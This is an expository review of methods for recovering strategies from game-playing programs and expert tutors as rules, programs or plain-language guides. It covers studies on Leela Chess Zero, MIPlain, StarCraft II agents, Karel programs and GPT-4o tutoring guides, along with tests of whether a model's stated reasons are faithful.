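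On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had previously failed, but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions helped much less, so the preference for safety is probably a major cause of the errors. But the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than uncover answers the network had already found. It may simply have made the network more likely to choose risky moves. That helps on puzzles, whose solutions are often sacrifices, but a cautious move may be better in an ordinary game. The researchers ran these tests on only one of Leela's networks.

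Leela's middle layers find attacks that it doesn't play, so anyone who looked only at those layers or only at its moves would misjudge it. Researchers could use the same technique to test one of AlphaZero's unnamed ideas, by weakening the idea's vector and checking whether the program goes back to the grandmaster's natural bishop move.

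## Can a recovered strategy be written as rules or in plain language?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas saw only examples, because nobody could describe what the examples had in common. Other researchers have turned records of behaviour into logical rules, short programs and written advice. This often works for simple strategies, but even a correct description can harm performance. In one experiment, people who read accurate rules for winning a small board game got worse at its hardest positions.

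### Michie's standard

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes three levels of machine learning that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they could have by studying the data themselves. *Learning to Play* (2026) classifies even AlphaGo as a weak learner by this standard.

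Later researchers mostly measured accuracy alone, because it was much easier to measure than comprehensibility. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-strong machine learning*, proposed a way to measure both. People study a rule briefly, put it away, and use it to classify new cases. Their average accuracy is the rule's comprehensibility, according to *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020). Later studies subtract the score of people who saw only the examples:

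effect of the explanation = average score with it − average score without it.

If people score 70 per cent with an explanation and 60 per cent without one, the explanation's effect is +10 points. A negative effect means people scored lower with the explanation.

Muggleton and colleagues used inductive logic programming to produce their rules. The program takes background facts, along with examples and counterexamples of a concept, and searches for rules that cover all the examples and none of the counterexamples. For instance, it could learn from family trees that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. People in the experiment could not reliably work out a concept of this kind from the examples alone, but they could apply the program's rule to new cases. The result met Michie's highest standard, though for classifying rather than playing a game.

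### A correct rule that made people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then tried to teach a game strategy. They first used noughts and crosses, but the explanations had no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. So they disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players claim territories on three islands. A player wins by holding either all the territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses.

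A program called MIPlain learned the winning strategy as logical rules. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In plain words, they are:

- **Win in one move:** complete a line.
- **Win in two:** make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
- **Win in three:** make exactly one pair, so that once your opponent has blocked it, you can win in two.

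Everyone in the experiment practised on nine positions and saw the right answers. Half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online whose starting scores were near the average.

The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. They helped with two-move wins (p = 0.028), but people who received them got worse at three-move wins (p = 0.005). The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit, since a p-value of 0.028 is fairly weak evidence when researchers test three kinds of position. A much smaller group of students showed no clear effect.

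Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call a cognitive window. A rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than working out the answer directly. The one-move rule saves no effort, because the player still has to look for the winning square. But counting pairs saves the player from searching through the replies to a two-move win. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, and people may have learned only part of it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) traces the idea to Michie, who wrote of a "human window" of programs that people can understand.

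The researchers estimated the limit from what people wrote about their own strategies. The online group rarely described more than two clauses' worth of the three-move strategy, and the students rarely more than four. These limits came from the same experiment they were meant to explain, so they need testing on a new game.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), the newest study, had less encouraging results. It taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If there are eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives only 0.54. A logic program learned the strategy, and language models turned its rules into explanations.

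Three language models, two of which had helped to write these explanations, rated them above the hand-made templates from earlier studies. But among 144 people, neither these explanations nor short ones written by experts led to significantly better scores than learning without explanations. Among the 56 people who had started well, the short expert explanations helped with circuits, but the longer, machine-written ones did not. The researchers found this after the main test had shown no significant benefit, so it is tentative. The firmer result is that the language models' ratings did not predict whether people would learn from an explanation.

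### Formulas for what happens when

MIPlain learned by playing, but to describe an existing player, researchers have to extract rules from records of its play. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) does this with temporal logic, a notation for time relations such as "at some point", "until" and "for the next 60 steps". The players fought battles in StarCraft II, aiming to destroy the enemy's command centre.

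1. They described every moment of 1,000 battles by 51 features, such as whether the player had aircraft or was advancing on the enemy.
2. They turned each battle into a list of numbers, based on which conditions held and which actions tended to follow others, and clustered the lists.
3. They filled in two templates with every available feature. One has the form "at some point condition C holds, and the player then does A for d steps". The other is "the player does A until goal G is reached". An action could count even if the player kept to it only 70 per cent of the time.
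4. They scored each formula by how much better it fitted the cluster than it fitted a player who moved at random.

If a formula is true of a share p of the cluster's battles and a share q of the random player's, its score is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

provided that p is at least q. A formula that is true of 90 per cent of the cluster and 10 per cent of random battles scores 1.76. If it is true of 80 per cent of random battles, it scores only 0.04, because it mostly describes what happens in any battle.

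One of the players was a program with six hand-written rules, so the researchers could compare their formulas with the actual rules. According to the formula for one cluster of battles, once the player had aircraft, they targeted the command centre for the next 60 steps. This was true of every battle in the cluster and almost none of the random player's. The program's actual rule was to attack the command centre with aircraft alone whenever it had any. According to another formula, the ground forces stayed still during the attack.

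The match was weaker elsewhere. The hand-written rules often depend on whether the player's force is stronger than the defenders. The researchers report that their method recovered this condition, but the formula linking an advantage to an attack on the command centre was true of only 2 per cent of the battles in its cluster. The test also favoured the method, because they had chosen the features partly by looking at the rules they hoped to recover. They judged the match by reading the formulas beside the rules. A stricter test would use the formulas to predict the player's next action.

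The other player had learned by reinforcement, and nobody knew its rules. It destroyed the command centre in 13 per cent of battles, compared with 52 per cent for the hand-written program. In its largest cluster it often captured a building and then wandered about. Sequeira and colleagues attribute the wandering to indecision, arguing that their method would have found a formula for any purposeful behaviour. But the method could find only strategies that fit its two templates and 51 features, so the wandering may have had a purpose that these could not express.

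### Events that come before a goal

Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce (2023), in *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games*, looked for a simpler kind of rule, a short list of events that lead up to a goal. In Pacman, for example, the player has to collect a power-up before killing a ghost. Their method works like this:

1. Choose a goal, such as killing a ghost. Collect games in which a trained program achieved it and games in which a random player did not.
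2. Cut the failed games to about the same length as the successful ones. Otherwise a long failure could contain almost every event by chance.
3. For each event, subtract the share of failed games that contain it from the share of successful ones. If the power-up appears in 100 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures, its score is 0.8. Drop events that score below 0.1.
4. Group the successful games by the events they contain. In each group, compare the shortest game with every other, using a method that biologists use to find matching stretches of DNA. The events that match, in order, become a candidate strategy.

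The researchers ran the procedure 50 times on each game. They found "power-up, kill a ghost" in every run of the game with ghosts. In a dungeon game, they found "collect gun, kill a monster" in 98 per cent of runs, but also "collect key, kill a monster" in 88 per cent, although the key only opens a door. For opening the door, they found "collect key, unlock door" in 68 per cent of runs and a longer version, which added a sword and a dead monster, in all of them.

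These percentages measure how repeatable each result is, not whether it is correct. The false steps probably appear because the successes came from a trained program and the failures from a random one. A trained program collects weapons, kills monsters and picks up the key in the same game, so these events all seem to lead to one another. Raising the cut-off would not solve the problem. With 100 games of each kind, the key scored about 0.22 as a step towards killing a monster and the weapons about 0.70, so a cut-off of 0.5 would correctly remove the key. But the weapons scored about 0.65 as a step towards opening the door, so that false step would remain.

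Researchers who control the game could settle this by removing the key and checking whether the player can still kill monsters. They should also check whether a weapon helps the player survive long enough to reach the door. If it does, the weapon might belong in the strategy after all.

### Programs that can be run

A strategy written as a program can be tested by running it. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) learned such programs for chess and a simple grid world.

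Their chess strategies are logical rules that take a position and suggest a move. To show the format, they wrote out the fork, a well-known tactic in which one piece attacks two others at once:

- Move a piece from square A to square B.
- In the new position, the piece on B attacks an enemy piece on one square.
- It also attacks an enemy piece on a different square.

They then used inductive logic programming to learn new rules from 1,297 moves by online beginners, and tested the rules on 100 more. They measured coverage, the share of positions in which a rule applies, and divergence, how far the rule's moves are from the player's, as judged by a chess engine. Both measures are necessary because a rule that applies in two positions out of 100 and matches the player's move each time has no divergence but describes very little of how they play.

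By Stockfish's evaluation, the moves suggested by the learned rules were closer to the beginners' moves than random moves were. This is a weak test, since almost any sensible chess advice would do better than random moves. The rules also describe how beginners play, so the result shows that the method can run on human games but not that it can recover expertise.

The grid tasks use Karel, a small language for teaching programming. A Karel program might make a robot move while the way ahead is clear and then turn left. Krishnan and colleagues trained a transformer on 50,000 such programs. It writes a new program one piece at a time, and the goal is a program that earns a high reward when run. The highest possible reward is 1.1. They compared the transformer with an earlier method, LEAPS.

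| Task | Reward: LEAPS | Reward: transformer | Programs tried: LEAPS | Programs tried: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a house | 0.16 | 0.23 | 3,627 | 59 |
| Mark four corners | 0.35 | 0.35 | 9,872 | 55 |
| Harvest a field | 0.61 | 0.66 | 11,708 | 28 |
| Escape a maze | 0.97 | 1.00 | 295 | 63 |
| Climb stairs | 0.74 | 1.10 | 298 | 49 |
| Top off markers | 0.80 | 0.66 | 30,278 | 63 |

The transformer did at least as well on five of the six tasks and tried far fewer programs. Some of the programs were poor, such as one that scored only 0.23 for cleaning a house. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the programs or play better after reading them, as Michie's standard requires.

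### Can a language model explain experts better than they can?

All these methods need someone to choose the features or events in advance. A language model can instead read ordinary records and answer in plain language. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*.

The study used 700 online conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each ends with a child's mistake and has two replies, one from the original novice tutor and one written later by an expert teacher. In one conversation, a child answered that Mike would have ten cookies left if he had four and ate three. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point. The expert also praised it, then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

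The researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, 320 of these conversations with both replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. It produced a guide with eight steps:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the student's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give a corrective example.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check for understanding.
8. End with positive reinforcement.

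For comparison, GPT-4o wrote a second guide without seeing any conversations, and a third based on the conversations but limited to three steps. The fourth guide came from an earlier project, in which researchers interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis, the method that surgical educators use, and summarised the tutors' decisions in three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. The last two steps each come with a list of about ten options.

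In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes, then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each replied to five mistakes, and most of these people read one of the guides first. The researchers averaged each reply's scores for usefulness and caring, then subtracted that average from the score of the expert's reply to the same mistake.

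| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guide | Novices' gap from experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, any length | 0.72 | −0.09 |

In both experiments, novices did better with the eight-step guide than with the experts' own guide. Those who read the eight-step guide scored about as well as the experts, while those who read the experts' guide closed only about half of the gap between novices and experts. The researchers repeated the first experiment with two newer models from Anthropic and got broadly similar results, but a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, wrote guides that did not help.

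About four-fifths of the advantage for novices using the eight-step guide came from caring. They closed 0.82 points more of the gap in caring than readers of the experts' guide did, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60 per cent of their replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The eight-step guide has a separate instruction to do this near the top, whereas the experts' guide lists encouraging the student as one of many options.

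The experts' guide also classifies a tutor's decisions but contains little advice on what to write, so part of its disadvantage may come from its format rather than from anything the experts couldn't put into words. Rewriting the same interviews as eight plain instructions would test this. Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the guide GPT-4o wrote without conversations was also a list of plain instructions and did no better than the experts' guide.

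### Whose strategy is in the guide?

A guide can produce good replies without describing how the experts think. In the first experiment, replies based on the eight-step guide scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own. If the scores are right, the guide is useful because it led to better replies, but that isn't evidence that the experts follow it.

The scores may also fail to capture what makes the experts better tutors. By subtraction, the experts' replies scored only about 0.04 points more than GPT-4o's replies with no guide. In the cookie example, both tutors praised the child, but only the expert suggested a way to see the mistake. A measure that weights warmth and usefulness equally could easily undervalue such a suggestion.

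Some of the steps can't have come from watching the experts carry them out. The records contain only one reply to each mistake, so they never show an expert checking a child's second attempt or ending a lesson. GPT-4o probably added these steps from what it had already learned about teaching.

Cho and colleagues argue that the model learned from the experts' behaviour. Guides based on only a few conversations produced weaker and less consistent replies, and quality levelled off as the number of conversations grew. They take this as a sign that the model was learning decisions and not just copying a style, but a model that copied style would also improve with more examples.

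The other argument is stronger. When GPT-4o was given either of two sets of general teaching tips from university websites, its replies scored about the same overall as those based on the eight-step guide, but 0.4 to 0.6 points lower for usefulness. So the guide seems to contain something specific to mathematics tutoring, even though its readers did better than those with the experts' guide mainly because of warmth.

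Researchers could test directly how faithful each guide is by asking its readers to predict experts' replies they haven't seen. Readers would look at a new mistake and say whether the expert gave a hint, asked a question or worked through an example. The guide that led to the best predictions would be the most faithful, whatever score its replies received. Testing whether a guide is useful would take another experiment with children, because nobody has checked whether those who received the higher-scoring replies learned more mathematics.

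### When the player gives its own reasons

The simplest way to get a description might be to have the player write one. This is safe when the player's policy consists of rules. MIPlain chooses moves by its rules about pairs, and a Karel robot follows its program, so in both cases the stated reason is the one that produced the action.

A language model's explanation of a choice may not be the reason it made that choice. For example, it might play a knight move in chess and explain that the knight attacks the king and a rook. This may be true of the position, but the model could have picked the move because it is common in similar games. Similarly, the shoppers who chose between identical stockings gave reasons that may not have led to their choices.

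In the recent tutoring study, for example, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write out its reasoning before it gave each score. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of eight experienced tutors, with a correlation of 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. But this agreement doesn't show that the written reasoning determined the scores. The model could write that a reply guides the student well but base the score on the reply's friendly opening. Adding "Great try!" to some replies without changing the rest of the text would show whether praise raises the usefulness score.

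Similar tests would work for a model that plays games:

- **Remove the reason.** Move the rook so that the knight no longer attacks it. If the model plays the same move, the double attack probably wasn't what decided it, unless the new position offers another good reason.
- **Change something the model didn't mention.** If moving a distant pawn changes its choice, the explanation left out something important.
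- **Assign it a move it didn't choose.** If it explains that move just as fluently, its explanations are weak evidence of how it decides.

Researchers who can read the network's activations can also weaken its representation of the idea named in the explanation and see whether the move changes, as in the experiments on Leela Chess Zero.

### A rule that is right 90 per cent of the time

A written strategy should predict what the player does (fidelity), be short, and help a learner. These aims can conflict, even in a simple case.

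Suppose an expert faces 100 chess positions in which the queen can take an undefended pawn. In 90 of them the pawn is free, and the expert takes it. In the other ten it is bait, and the queen would be trapped, so the expert leaves it alone. A club player takes the pawn every time. Compare two rules:

- **Short:** take the pawn.
- **Longer:** take the pawn unless the queen would then have fewer than two safe squares to go to.

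Counting squares is only a rough guide to whether a queen is trapped, so suppose a player following the longer rule refuses eight of the ten baits but also two free pawns.

| | Short rule | Longer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's captures predicted | 90 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Expert's refusals predicted | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| All the expert's choices | 90% | 96% |
| Average of captures and refusals | 50% | 89% |
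| All the club player's choices | 100% | 90% |

The short rule predicts 90 per cent of the expert's choices, but it describes the club player better than the expert because it fails on exactly the ten positions where the two differ. Balanced accuracy, in the fourth row, reveals this problem by giving captures and refusals equal weight. Scoring the rules only on those ten positions would reveal it even more clearly, since the short rule would get none right and the longer rule would get eight.

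The same thing happens with real traces. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, studied a program that collected fuel and headed for a goal while an enemy chased it. They fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict what the program would go for next. One branch predicts that it will go straight to the goal if the goal is closer than a certain fuel pod. They limited the tree's size to keep it readable. The tree was right 78 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy, which weights each strategy equally, was only 44 per cent, so it must have done much worse on some of the rarer strategies than on the common ones.

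A longer list of exceptions would raise fidelity, but readers may not be able to use it, as the three-move rule in the Island Game suggests. Which rule is more useful also depends on who is learning. The club player would learn nothing from the short rule, but would save the queen eight times and give up two pawns by following the longer one. For a beginner who overlooks half of the free pawns, the short rule might be the better first lesson, even though it leaves out everything that distinguishes an expert.
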